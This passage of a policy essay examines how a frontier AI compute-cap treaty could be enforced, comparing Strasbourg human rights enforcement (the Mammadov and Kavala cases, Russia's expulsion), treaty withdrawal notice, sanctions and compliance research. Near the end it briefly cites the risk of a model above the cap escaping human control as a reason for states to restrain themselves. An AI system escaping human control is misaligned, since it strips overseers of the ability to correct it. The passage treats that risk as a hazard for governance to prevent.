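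As a last step, Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Statute lets the Committee suspend a member's right to representation for a serious violation of the organisation's principles, ask it to withdraw, and expel it if it doesn't. Just before this, under a joint procedure agreed in 2020, the Secretary General and the Parliamentary Assembly agree on steps with the Committee, which gives the state another chance to negotiate.

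The Committee has started infringement proceedings only twice.

| | Ilgar Mammadov (Azerbaijan) | Osman Kavala (Türkiye) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | February 2013 | October 2017 |
| First judgment | 22 May 2014 | 10 December 2019 |
| Committee refers the case back to the Court | 5 December 2017 | 2 February 2022 |
| Ruling that the state had failed to comply | 29 May 2019 | 11 July 2022 |
| Release | 13 August 2018 | Still in prison on 6 December 2026 |

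### Mammadov v. Azerbaijan

Ilgar Mammadov was an opposition politician who planned to run for president of Azerbaijan in 2013. That January he travelled to the town of Ismayilli after a riot and blogged about what he saw. The authorities arrested him the following month, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison over the disorder. In 2014 the Strasbourg judges found that Azerbaijan had detained him without reasonable suspicion, and that its real purpose was to silence or punish him for criticising the government.

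The Committee called for Ilgar Mammadov's release for three years, in ordinary decisions and interim resolutions, before it gave Azerbaijan formal notice in October 2017 and referred the case to the Court that December. An Azerbaijani appeal court released him on probation in August 2018, nine and a half months before the Grand Chamber ruled. The supreme court acquitted him in April 2020, and the Committee closed the case that September.

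Mammadov's release and acquittal are the best result that infringement proceedings have produced. His release came before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have caused it, though the threat of one may have. The acquittal was probably a response to the ruling, since the Grand Chamber had made it clear that conditional release did not undo an abusive prosecution. But Mammadov had already served five and a half years of his seven-year sentence, so the government gave up much less by releasing him in 2018 than it would have in 2014.

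### Kavala v. Türkiye

Kavala had spent years setting up and supporting civil society organisations when police detained him on 18 October 2017. Prosecutors accused him of trying to overthrow the government through the Gezi Park protests of 2013, and of involvement in the attempted coup of 2016. In December 2019 the Court found that Türkiye had detained him to silence him, and called for his immediate release. An Istanbul court acquitted him of the Gezi charges in February 2020, but the authorities detained him again the same day.

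The Committee gave Türkiye formal notice in December 2021. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe’s Committee of Ministers takes a tougher line* (2021) called this the first step in a long procedure that could lead to sanctions. On 25 April 2022, with the case already before the Grand Chamber, an Istanbul court sentenced Kavala to life in prison without parole. The Grand Chamber ruled in July that Türkiye had failed to comply with the 2019 judgment. No sanctions followed, and Türkiye's top appeal court upheld the conviction in September 2023.

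Kavala brought a second application, and on 25 August 2026 the Grand Chamber again ruled for him, by 15 votes to 2. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) announced that Türkiye must release him at the earliest possible date and that his conviction must be regarded as "null and void" under the Convention. The judges also found a systemic problem, in which prosecutors used broadly interpreted criminal laws against politicians, journalists and human rights defenders, and the courts were open to executive influence. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other groups said that the Council of Europe had yet to take meaningful action to make Türkiye comply.

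Türkiye filed an *Updated Action Plan* (2026) three days after the judgment. It points out that Kavala has a year to ask for a retrial and promises information if he does, but it contains no step towards releasing him. Much of the rest defends the independence of Türkiye's judges, partly by citing speeches in which the president and the justice minister praise judicial independence. A secretariat that reviews written plans can identify this as padding, but it can't make the government write a better plan.

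The Committee replied on 16 September, deploring Kavala's continued detention and asking for concrete information about his release by 14 October (Council of Europe, *Kavala v. Türkiye*, 2026). It said it would consider "taking further action" by its December meeting. It had already threatened in June to take further action in September, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom.

Kavala's lawyers asked for a retrial, but an Istanbul court refused on 13 October, the day before the Committee's deadline. According to Bianet's *Mahkeme bir kez daha AİHM’nin Osman Kavala kararını tanımadı* (2026), the judges wrote that the Strasbourg court was not a court of appeal and that Kavala should have exhausted his remedies in Türkiye first, because otherwise an international court would be interfering with a sovereign state's judicial power. Bianet's *Yargı, AİHM'nin Osman Kavala'yı tahliye kararına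 uymayı bir kez daha reddetti* (2026) reports that a second Istanbul court upheld the refusal on 13 November on the same ground of unexhausted remedies, which Strasbourg had already rejected.

When the Committee met again from 1 to 3 December, it pressed Türkiye over the thousands of people convicted of terrorism for alleged links to the Gülen religious movement. Turkish courts had granted 1,499 of 1,598 retrial requests in those cases, but only 24 retrials had ended in a final acquittal, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026). No new step over Kavala seems to have become public by 6 December. He was still in prison that day, when Bianet reported in *Osman Kavala’nın avukatlarından HSK'ya suç duyurusu, Bakanlığa başvuru* (2026) that his lawyers had filed a complaint against the judges who refused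 the retrial.

Türkiye's courts will reopen cases after a Strasbourg judgment, and did so for 94% of those requests, but they have not done so for the prisoner the Committee has pressed hardest about. The Committee's threats have also lost force through repetition. In the similar case of Selahattin Demirtaş, a former leader of a pro-Kurdish party, it has not started infringement proceedings. On 16 September it urged Türkiye "once again" to release him (Council of Europe, *Selahattin Demirtaş (No. 2) group v. Turkey*, 2026).

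This history holds two lessons for an AI agreement. State A's courts might also declare the tribunal's order invalid, perhaps after B sues to protect its property, and the government could then present its refusal as respect for independent judges. The law that names an official to cut off the data centre should therefore bar domestic courts from suspending the tribunal's orders. The agreement should also attach a specific consequence to each missed deadline, because a committee that needs 31 votes for each new measure will mostly repeat what it did last time.

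### Azerbaijan's silence and Russia's expulsion

Azerbaijan released Mammadov, but it has told the Committee of Ministers nothing about carrying out judgments since March 2025, according to the Council of Europe. It had 397 cases pending at the end of 2025, about a tenth of all those against member states. Relations had been poor since January 2024, when the Parliamentary Assembly refused to accept the credentials of Azerbaijan's delegation. The government still has its seat on the Committee and can vote on how other countries carry out their judgments.

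Silence is an effective tactic in a system that relies on governments' own reports. The Committee can still read submissions from lawyers and campaign groups, but it has no government plan to criticise and nobody to negotiate with. An AI agreement with its own inspectors would be less vulnerable to this tactic, as long as the state kept letting them in.

Russia's case shows what happens after expulsion, the Council of Europe's last resort, which it had been reluctant to use. When the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights over Crimea in 2014, Russia stayed away, and in 2017 it stopped paying its contribution to the budget. The Assembly restored the rights in 2019, largely because many members feared that Russia would leave and its citizens would lose access to the Court. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Committee of Ministers suspended it the next day.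 Russia announced on 15 March that it was leaving, and the Committee expelled it on 16 March, after 26 years of membership.

Russia had 3,025 cases pending at the end of 2025, almost 44% of the total. Azerbaijan had another 397, so nearly half of the cases the Committee supervises concern two governments that don't respond to it. The Committee still supervises Russia's cases, and in December 2025 it adopted its first decision on *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, according to the Council of Europe's *Implementing the European Court's judgments*. The present Russian government ignores such decisions, but they keep a record that a future one might act on.

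Expulsion is the strongest threat in the Statute, but using it ends most of the leverage that came with membership. A government outside the organisation has no vote to lose and doesn't have to face other members four times a year, and people in its territory can't complain to the Court about new violations. Diplomats who understand this hesitate to expel anyone, and governments like Türkiye's can count on that. The Committee did expel Russia, but for invading a neighbour, and it has never expelled a state for refusing to carry out a judgment.

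There is still a case for expulsion. A member that defies the rules for years shows the others that they can too, and it can obstruct the organisation from inside. Leaving also does not have to be permanent. Greece's military government withdrew from the Council of Europe in December 1969, just before a vote on suspending it, and democratic Greece rejoined in 1974. But the dictatorship did not fall because it had left, so Greece's return is weak evidence that exclusion works.

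The dilemma is worse for AI. When Russia left, the people who lost protection were mainly those under Russian control. Expelling State A from an AI agreement would free it from the compute cap and end inspections, exposing everyone to the danger from its next model. An AI agreement should therefore not allow expulsion. It should let the parties suspend State A's vote and benefits while leaving its duties in place. The parties to the chemical weapons treaty did this to Syria in 2021, taking away its vote and its right to hold office while still requiring it to declare its weapons and admit inspectors.

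### Leaving the Convention

A state can also choose to withdraw under Article 58 of the Convention, on six months' notice, once it has been a party for five years. It remains responsible for anything it did before the notice period ended. The same rule applies to expelled states, so the Court can still hear complaints about what Russia did up to 16 September 2022, six months after its expulsion.

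Only Greece has used Article 58, but politicians in several countries talk about leaving, mostly because of migration. The debate has gone furthest in the United Kingdom. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to take the country out of the Convention if her party won the next election, and Reform UK had already made the same promise. The Labour government wanted to stay but change how judges apply the Convention to migrants. In May 2025 the leaders of nine other states, including Italy, Denmark and Poland, complained in an open letter that the Court had made it too hard to expel foreign criminals, but they did not propose to leave.

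Supporters of leaving argue that elected governments should decide who may stay in a country, and that foreign judges have stretched the Convention well beyond what states agreed to in 1950. Opponents reply that the Court blocks few removals, and that a British exit would encourage governments with much worse records. They also point out that the 1998 peace agreement in Northern Ireland relies on the Convention, and that the European Union could end its co-operation with the UK on policing and criminal justice if the UK left. Such ties probably discourage exit more than the six-month notice period does, and an AI agreement could create its own by making chip sales and research partnerships depend on membership.

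### How much notice an AI agreement should require

A party can sometimes leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, but it would have to argue that the other parties had meant to allow this or that circumstances had changed fundamentally. Powerful states are unlikely to accept those limits on leaving for a technology that changes so quickly. Finke therefore expects a withdrawal clause and proposes four months' notice.

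The proposal addresses the threat that a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but Finke bases the notice period on the existing construction record of about four months. That is shorter than most treaties require, falling at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements.

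Company B's figures provide a test of this. Suppose a party notices the outsider's construction 60 days after it starts and gives notice at once. The outsider finishes building on day 122 and, with a cluster like B's, finishes training a model of 3 × 10^27 operations on day 242. Meanwhile, the party's own developer uses the notice period to train a lawful model up to the cap. When the notice ends on day 182, the developer can continue past the cap, but it needs another 80 days and finishes on day 262. Even a four-month notice period is therefore about three weeks too long, unless somebody spots the construction sooner. If the outsider takes 12 months to build, four months is easily short enough.

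Finke's scenario doesn't cover the opposite danger, that State A leaves because it wants to race. B already has 290,000 chips. It reaches the cap lawfully during the notice period, saves the model, and resumes training on the day the withdrawal takes effect.

| Notice period | B finishes, counting from the day of notice |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Day 171 |
| 4 months | Day 202 |
| 6 months | Day 263 |
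| 12 months | Day 445 |

Suppose another country has also saved a model at the cap but has to build a cluster to match B's. The two will finish at the same time if the notice period is as long as the construction. Four months' notice is enough only if that country matches the record for construction speed. If it needs 12 months, B will be eight months ahead. No single notice period can therefore suit both parties that fear an outsider, which need it to be short, and parties that fear each other, which need it to be long.

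The drafters could separate the two problems. If an outsider starts building, all the parties face the same threat and none needs to leave. Once inspectors had confirmed the construction, the committee could raise the cap for everyone within two weeks. Individual withdrawal could then require 12 months' notice. Finke acknowledges that construction times may change and that reliable monitoring of outsiders would weaken the argument for a short period, so the committee should review the figure every year.

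A long notice period helps only if states respect it. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only one day of notice remained. The United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea has nuclear weapons. Six months' notice is therefore better than twelve if the major powers would honour only the shorter period.

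Withdrawal should not cancel a case that has already begun. Otherwise, State A could give notice when the inspectors found the breach and leave before the judges ruled. The agreement should go slightly further than Article 58 by keeping State A bound to seal any model trained in breach of the cap and allowing inspectors to return to check the seal. The bank should also keep the deposit on B's chips after State A leaves. A state that has left may ignore these obligations, but the other parties will then have a lawful claim against it.

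### Sanctions against small and large parties

Finke expects violations of an AI agreement to lead to sanctions or be brought before the United Nations Security Council, as under other treaties. How well these responses work depends greatly on whether State A is a small country that hosts Company B's data centres or one of the two leading AI powers.

The parties could stop selling chips to State A. A small State A makes none of its own, and very few companies elsewhere can supply them, so it would be hard to get around a ban except by smuggling. The ban would take effect slowly, because B's 290,000 chips would go on working, and they are enough to run the forbidden model and train others. If B's cluster started out equal to the leading ones and those doubled in size every year, it would be an eighth of their size after three years. Because most of the harm to B would come later, the ban is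 more useful as a threat than as a remedy.

The United States designs most of the leading chips, so a ban on chip sales to it would make little sense. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, and Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. This suggests that a large country with its own engineers and factories can stay close to the frontier under a chip ban, although the evidence is imperfect because Washington has changed the rules several times and the gap might have been smaller without the restrictions.

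Refusing to buy from B would be more effective than cutting off its access to foreign AI models, because a state that has just broken the cap needs those models less than anyone. A company in a small country earns most of its revenue abroad, so a ban on its products in 29 other countries could wipe out the profit from the breach. A ban would hurt an American or Chinese developer less, because it has a huge home market. The countries imposing the ban might even suffer more than the developer if their hospitals and banks had come to depend on its models.

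The agreement might also provide shared benefits, such as computing time in a common facility or early access to drugs discovered by AI. A small party could lose a lot if the others suspended these benefits, but a leading power would probably supply most of them and could retaliate by withholding its share.

Countermeasures give the parties more freedom, since they can suspend obligations they owe State A under other treaties. They should not respond by breaking the cap themselves. Countries can answer a tariff with a tariff, but a second forbidden model would not protect anyone from the first. Trade retaliation would be safer, though small countries struggle to make it effective. Antigua and Barbuda won a World Trade Organization case over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept its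 restrictions. A group of countries with the combined economic weight of the European Union and Japan would do better, at considerable cost to themselves.

The Security Council can make sanctions binding on every member of the United Nations, including countries outside the AI agreement. Such sanctions would be the strongest response if State A were small, though North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of them. The Council could not impose them on the United States or China, because each can veto a resolution against itself or an ally.

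Governments have partly avoided the Security Council veto once, in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, the Council's earlier sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The Council could adopt a similar resolution when an AI agreement takes effect, though its permanent members would be much more willing to apply the procedure to other states than to themselves.

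### State A refuses

Suppose the tribunal's judgment against State A is final, and State A's government announces that the model has become essential to national security and that no foreign inspector will seal it. Under Strasbourg's procedures, the other governments would spend months or years expressing concern. In Kavala's case, two years and seven months passed between the first judgment and the ruling that Türkiye had not complied with it. The parties to an AI agreement could work through its responses in a few weeks.

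| Day after the judgment | Response |
|---|---|
| 3 | The committee meets and hears State A's reasons |
| 14 | The deadline for sealing the model passes, and the secretariat certifies that State A has refused |
| 15 | The daily penalty begins |
| 21 | State A loses its vote and its chip deliveries, unless 20 of the 29 other parties object |
| 30 | The other parties stop buying from Company B |
| 60 | The tribunal rules on any dispute about the facts, such as whether the model is still running |

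A second ruling is useful only if the facts are in dispute. The Grand Chamber took 540 days to decide that Azerbaijan had not complied and 159 days to decide the same about Türkiye, although neither man's whereabouts were in doubt. Inspectors can usually establish whether State A has let them seal a file. The sanctions should start when the inspectors certify that it has not, and end if the tribunal finds that they were wrong.

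This might work if State A is small. At $10 million a day, the penalty would empty a $1 billion account in 100 days, and B would lose its foreign customers well before that. B's shareholders would then want a settlement even if the government didn't. The parties should say from the start that the trade and chip sanctions will end on the day inspectors seal the model, so that State A always has something to gain by giving in. They should also offer it a face-saving way to do so, such as inspectors from countries it trusts.

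If State A is a leading power, it will probably refuse to refill the account. It will probably also buy or make its chips at home and veto any action in the Security Council. It may also give notice of withdrawal. With a 12-month notice period, it would still be formally bound by the cap for another year, and by the order to seal the model for longer. Some draft treaties would let the parties act directly against a forbidden data centre, but doing so against a country with nuclear weapons would be extraordinarily dangerous.

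The other parties would then have to choose between keeping the cap, which would leave State A ahead, and raising it so their own companies could catch up, which would bring back the race the agreement was meant to prevent. They could keep the cap for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while they imposed trade sanctions and tried to negotiate. B's rivals would lobby hard against waiting. How long the parties held out would depend on how dangerous they thought the model was and whether they believed State A could still be persuaded to come back.

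## Why states comply with Strasbourg judgments, and whether the reasons hold for AI

Unlike Türkiye's government in the Kavala case, most governments eventually carry out most Strasbourg judgments, although the Council of Europe has little to threaten them with. Whether the system would work for AI depends on why they comply. If the judges and diplomats are the reason, an AI agreement could appoint its own. But governments may comply because the judgments require little of them, or because their own courts and voters press them to. In that case, the same institutions might achieve much less against State A.

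### Reading a compliance rate

The Oslo political scientist Øyvind Stiansen, in *Delayed but not Derailed*, analysed 4,536 leading cases from 1959 to June 2016. The Committee of Ministers had closed 71.5% of them by then.

This figure is easy to misread. Some of the judgments were recent, so governments had had little time to act. But at least a quarter of the cases required only payment, because the state had already fixed the problem or had nothing else to fix. Grouping these cases with ones that call for a new law makes governments look more compliant than they are.

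Countries also send different kinds of cases to Strasbourg. *Unpacking the Partnership* explains that national authorities turn the Court's rulings into general rules and use them to put right violations at home. A country whose courts do this well will send Strasbourg mostly the cases that its own judges found difficult, and may then look worse on a simple percentage of judgments carried out. An AI tribunal's cases would be selected in another way, because it would hear only about breaches that inspectors had found. States could carry out all its judgments even if half the world's large training runs were illegal and undetected.

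Stiansen counts a state as having complied on the day the Committee adopts its final resolution. That is probably the best measure available, but it depends on what the Committee will accept. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), the Court ruled against a law that stopped nearly all convicted prisoners from voting. British governments resisted for twelve years, then let prisoners on temporary release vote without changing the law. The justice secretary expected this to affect up to 100 people at a time. The Committee closed the case in 2018.

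Andreas von Staden's book *Strategies of Compliance with the European Court of Human Rights* (2018), which concentrates on Britain and Germany, argues that this kind of minimal compliance is common. Democratic governments feel bound to obey the Court, but they look for the least demanding measure that will satisfy it. Such a government would seal Company B's model and then write the narrowest licensing law the committee would accept.

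### What speeds up execution

Mungiu-Pippidi and Anagnostou compared nine states in *Domestic Implementation of Human Rights Judgments in Europe* and found that execution depended heavily on the quality of a state's legal institutions and the effectiveness of its government. Where these were strong, execution seldom stalled, even when political leaders disliked the judgments. Voeten (2014) replied to that article in *Domestic implementation of European Court of Human Rights judgments*, which Stiansen cites for the practice of counting only leading cases.

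Comparing countries is difficult because some receive harder judgments than others. Stiansen allowed for this by recording which measures each judgment required, and still found that state capacity mattered. Cases closed at a rate about 37% higher for states at the upper quartile of an index of bureaucratic quality and law and order than for those at the lower quartile. Capacity isn't the only factor, though. Stiansen notes an earlier finding by Grewal and Voeten that new democracies carry out judgments faster than established ones, and the newer data show the same pattern. Perhaps new democracies have more to gain from a good reputation.

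About a quarter of judgments require a new law, and these take longer. Stiansen's coefficients imply that one year after the judgment, such a case closes at slightly less than half the rate of a similar case that needs no law. After ten years, it closes at about three quarters of that case's rate. Needing a law therefore delays execution but doesn't seem to make permanent refusal more likely. In *Dalban v. Romania* (1999), the Court found that Romania's defamation laws violated freedom of expression. The government acted fairly quickly, but parliament did not pass the permanent law until 2006. The constitutional court then overturned it, and Romania did not fully comply until 2011. State A's licensing law could face similar delays.

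Governments also comply because people at home make refusal awkward, as Courtney Hillebrecht explains. In a passage that Stiansen quotes, Hillebrecht writes that judgments "arm judiciaries, legislatures, and civil society actors" with a plan for reforms that their leaders may not want. An opposition politician can then accuse the government of breaking the law instead of merely disagreeing with its policy. For this to work, people at home must be able to notice that the government is stalling, as Stiansen (2023) pointed out in a talk in Strasbourg, *Compliance by Member States with Specific Indications given by the European Court*.

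The best evidence for this explanation comes from judgments in which the Court tells the state what to do. Stiansen (2019), in *Directing Compliance?*, found 143 leading cases of this kind. On average they closed 4.4 years later than the rest, but judges mostly give instructions in hard cases against states with weak institutions. When Stiansen compared 134 of these cases with 118 similar ones without instructions, those with instructions closed 2.3 years sooner, or about two years sooner after further adjustments.

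The benefit depended on how well a country's voters, courts, press and campaigners could hold the government to account.

| Level of accountability at home | Effect of specific instructions |
|---|---|
| Azerbaijan in 2016, the lowest in the sample | About zero |
| Turkey in 2004, the median | 1.7 years sooner |
| United Kingdom in 2012, the highest | 3.7 years sooner, with a wide margin of error |

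This kind of comparison can adjust only for recorded differences. The judges might, for instance, have been more specific when they sensed that a government was about to give in. Still, Hillebrecht's account would predict this pattern. Precise orders from an AI tribunal probably wouldn't make a government comply if nobody at home can challenge it.

### Would the law have changed anyway?

When a country legalises something a few years after the Court condemns the ban, the judgment may have caused the change, or public opinion may already have been moving that way. Helfer and Voeten (2014), in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, tried to separate these explanations by studying gay and transgender rights. They matched the Court's rulings with the laws of every Council of Europe member, including countries that were not parties to the cases. They also tracked policies on which the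 Court had not ruled, to measure how fast the law was changing without a ruling.

They found that a judgment against one country substantially raised the chance of reform in the others. The Monkey Cage's *The imperfect but real effects of international institutions on LGBT rights* (2013) explains that the judgments made a difference where the public was hostile but the government was not firmly opposed. Tolerant countries with urban, secular governments changed their laws without the Court's help, and rural, religious or nationalist governments resisted however the Court ruled. These findings cover only LGBT rights, on which European attitudes were changing unusually fast, so the effect may be smaller for other subjects.

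An AI judgment could influence governments in a similar middle position. After a ruling against State A, a country with a few large data centres and no strong view about AI might start asking its own developers for chip accounts. A government determined to win an AI race would probably ignore the ruling, as the nationalist governments did. If State A kept the model and prospered, that government might also conclude that defying the court works.

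### Dialogue or punishment

Lawyers and political scientists have also debated why states keep treaties in general. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their promises. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically, but they find the assumption useful. Officials follow established rules partly because weighing the advantages and drawbacks afresh each time takes effort. Governments have also usually spent years shaping a treaty to suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to keep their word.

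On this view, deliberate cheating is rare. Most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or large changes take time. A state may also find it hard to control private companies. Chayes and Chayes cite Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany although both governments wanted to prevent such exports. The right response is to clarify the rule, offer help and make everyone's conduct more visible. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the banned chemicals. Most of the others were poor countries that needed technical help, and the parties set up a group of experts to look into the problem.

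Chayes and Chayes don't expect perfect compliance. They compare a treaty to a speed limit on an American highway, where the police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over it. They expect states to be stricter about security, but find some tolerance even there. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, where its 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States did not allow one. The Americans complained for years but never seriously tried to leave the treaty, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

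Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but deny that this shows punishment is unnecessary. They imagine orchestras that make no more mistakes at concerts after a 75% cut in rehearsals, because they have switched to easier music. A school board member counts the mistakes and wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, states avoid signing treaties they would be tempted to break.

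The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, was shallow because it let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. In a simple model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues calculate how much retaliation each must threaten to stop the other from cheating. A tariff cut of 5% requires a threat of two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating on a larger cut is too great.

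Their example closest to a compute cap is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by about 20%. Ambiguity doesn't explain this, since the limit was a number of tons, and neither does inability, since both navies could have built smaller ships.

The Strasbourg record partly supports both sides. Weak administration causes much of the delay, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and the secretariat's advice helps. But the system has failed most clearly when a judgment threatened a government's hold on power or its conduct of a war, which is when governments are most tempted to refuse. Yet Romania changed its law without punishment from other states. If Hillebrecht is right, voters, judges and opposition politicians can punish a government that refuses, so other states don't have to.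 An AI agreement would need more foreign pressure wherever that domestic pressure is missing.

Both schools also cite the same success as evidence. A 1954 treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years they discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began to require tankers to have separate tanks to keep ballast water from mixing with oil. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had them, which fits the argument for openness. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day.

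An AI agreement could follow the tanker example by focusing on chips, which are easier to check than the calculations they perform. If electricity companies and chip suppliers had to refuse service to unregistered clusters, the operators of those clusters would be penalised long before a tribunal met.

### Strasbourg's conditions and a compute cap

National courts carry out much of the enforcement of Strasbourg judgments. Turkish courts, for example, began to follow a 2004 judgment on married women's surnames although parliament had not changed the law. An AI agreement could rely less on the courts of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts without an act of Congress. Congress could pass such an act for judgments under an AI agreement.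 A similar Chinese law would be less reliable, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, which could tell judges when not to apply it.

Foreign judges can also provoke resentment. When the Court ruled in 2008 against Norway's ban on political advertising on television, a minister complained that seven judges, "including one from Azerbaijan", could override the Norwegian parliament. American politicians would surely object at least as loudly to a Chinese judge. Such complaints may not lead to refusal, since Stiansen found no sign that states were slower to change a law after the Court had rejected their claim that the matter was theirs to decide. But the United States might be less willing to comply than Norway, because it would be defending its lead in a strategic technology rather than a rule about television.

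The Strasbourg system also relies on people with a reason to sue. After a forbidden training run, a rival company in State A might bring the case. If Company D had obeyed the cap and lost customers to B's model, it would have the money and motive to sue, and State A's licensing law could give it the right to do so. This would work badly if State A had ordered the run, since D would be suing over its own government's project, and it wouldn't work at all if B were the only large developer in the country.

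The biggest difference is probably the strategic risk of complying. Britain was no weaker after the police deleted John Catt's records, and it would have been no weaker if Hungary had gone on publishing tax debtors' addresses. A state that stops an AI project may fall behind a rival that secretly continues, so its willingness to comply depends on what it believes the rival is doing. The Strasbourg system has rarely faced that kind of fear, and had little success when it did, in the cases about Russia's wars.

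Members of the Council of Europe vary in size, but a government there usually faces many others whose opinion it values, and no single ally can shield it from their disapproval. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would matter so much that disapproval from the other parties might have little effect. Compliance would depend largely on whether each was willing to confront the other and perhaps damage their relations on trade or Taiwan.

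Repeated dealings might also give states less reason to comply with an AI agreement. European governments expect to be dealing with one another in thirty years, while a government in an AI race may not expect it to last five. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units a year to State A, and the other parties would end it for good after a breach. If State A values each year 5% less than the one before, the future of the agreement is worth 190 units today, and a breach is worthwhile only if it gains State A more than that. If State A also thinks there is an even chance each year that somebody's lead in AI will become decisive and the agreement will stop mattering, the same future is worth only about 9 units.

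### What AI has in its favour

Other states would care much more about an AI breach than about a human rights violation. As Stiansen observes, human rights judgments usually concern matters inside one country, so its neighbours have little reason to enforce them. State A's forbidden model could endanger everyone, and the other parties might make real sacrifices to have it sealed. Their pressure could make up for some of the missing pressure from voters and courts, provided that they were strong enough to hurt State A.

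There are also few frontier developers and chip factories to watch, and large clusters are hard to hide. Downs and colleagues suggest that deep agreements often have few members because a small group of committed states can set and enforce stricter rules. A chip agreement could start this way if its members included the main chip-making countries. It couldn't leave out either leading power for long, even if that power was reluctant to join.

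States should have less trouble finding the capacity to comply with rulings on AI than with Strasbourg judgments. The governments of the leading AI states have plenty of engineers and officials, and an official who already has the legal power can stop a training run in an afternoon. A state that fails to switch off a data centre can less easily blame a lack of capacity than Italy can over the waste in Campania, so the other parties can tell sooner whether it is unable or unwilling to comply.

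The most important advantage may be a shared fear of catastrophe. If State A believes that a model trained above the cap might well escape human control, it has a reason to hold back whether or not anyone punishes it. Suppose it values a lead in AI at 100 units and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. If it trusts its rivals to hold back, it should do the same whenever it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 9%. But a government that puts the chance at 5% will want to go ahead, and its rivals can't tell which figure it believes. Better evidence about the danger could therefore improve compliance more than a larger fine would. Downs and colleagues similarly concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

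Rivals can keep an agreement about strategic weapons without a common court. The Cold War treaty on missile defence survived a dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But each side could destroy the other throughout, so a small violation gave neither a decisive advantage. A lead in AI might be decisive, especially if the forbidden model helped its owner build the next one.

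Governments could also start with light duties. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. Chayes and Chayes regard this as a sensible way to build a demanding agreement, and an AI agreement could similarly begin with a chip register and add a cap later. Downs and colleagues would warn that states that comply with the register may not respect the cap. They point to world trade, where governments that agreed to lower their barriers further in the 1990s also made it much harder to block retaliation against a member that broke the rules.

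## Putting together an enforcement body for a frontier AI agreement

Whoever enforces an AI agreement must find out what happened, rule on whether it was a breach, make sure the state puts it right, and penalize the state if it won't. The Strasbourg system is reasonably good at ruling on breaches and supervising remedies, but it has no inspectors and few sanctions. Other treaties divide this work differently.

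### How other treaties divide the work

| Body | Who finds the facts | Who rules on a breach | Who supervises the cure | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | The parties to the case | Judges | A committee of all members | Suspension or expulsion |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Permanent inspectors | Governments, mainly through a 41-member council | The same council | Loss of rights, referral to the United Nations |
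| International Atomic Energy Agency | Permanent inspectors | A 35-member board of governments | The same board | Loss of assistance, referral to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol | Mostly states' own reports | All the parties, advised by a ten-member committee | The same committee | Help first, then trade limits |
| World Trade Organization | The parties to the case | Panels of experts | The winner, who can complain again | Authorised retaliation |
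| Inter-American Court | The parties to the case | Judges | The same judges | A report to the region's governments |

None of these six bodies has both inspectors and judges. Governments that let foreign inspectors into their nuclear and chemical plants have kept the power to decide how to respond to what the inspectors find. Where governments have accepted judges, the judges rely mostly on evidence from the parties. An AI agreement needs inspectors because nobody else will notice a forbidden training run, and it probably needs judges because the evidence will be disputed. Its drafters therefore can't copy any of the six in full.

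The European Union comes closest to combining the two. Under the Euratom treaty, the European Commission inspects civil nuclear material and can penalise companies directly. In 1990 it put a German fuel company under outside administration for four months after the company lost track of some material, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993. But all the states concerned already accepted that court's authority.

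The nuclear agency's record on Iran shows that a political board can be slow. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002. Several members of the agency's Board of Governors preferred to negotiate, so the board did not formally find Iran in breach until September 2005. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. The chemical weapons treaty has a better rule for urgent cases. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, so a few allies of the suspected country can't stop it.

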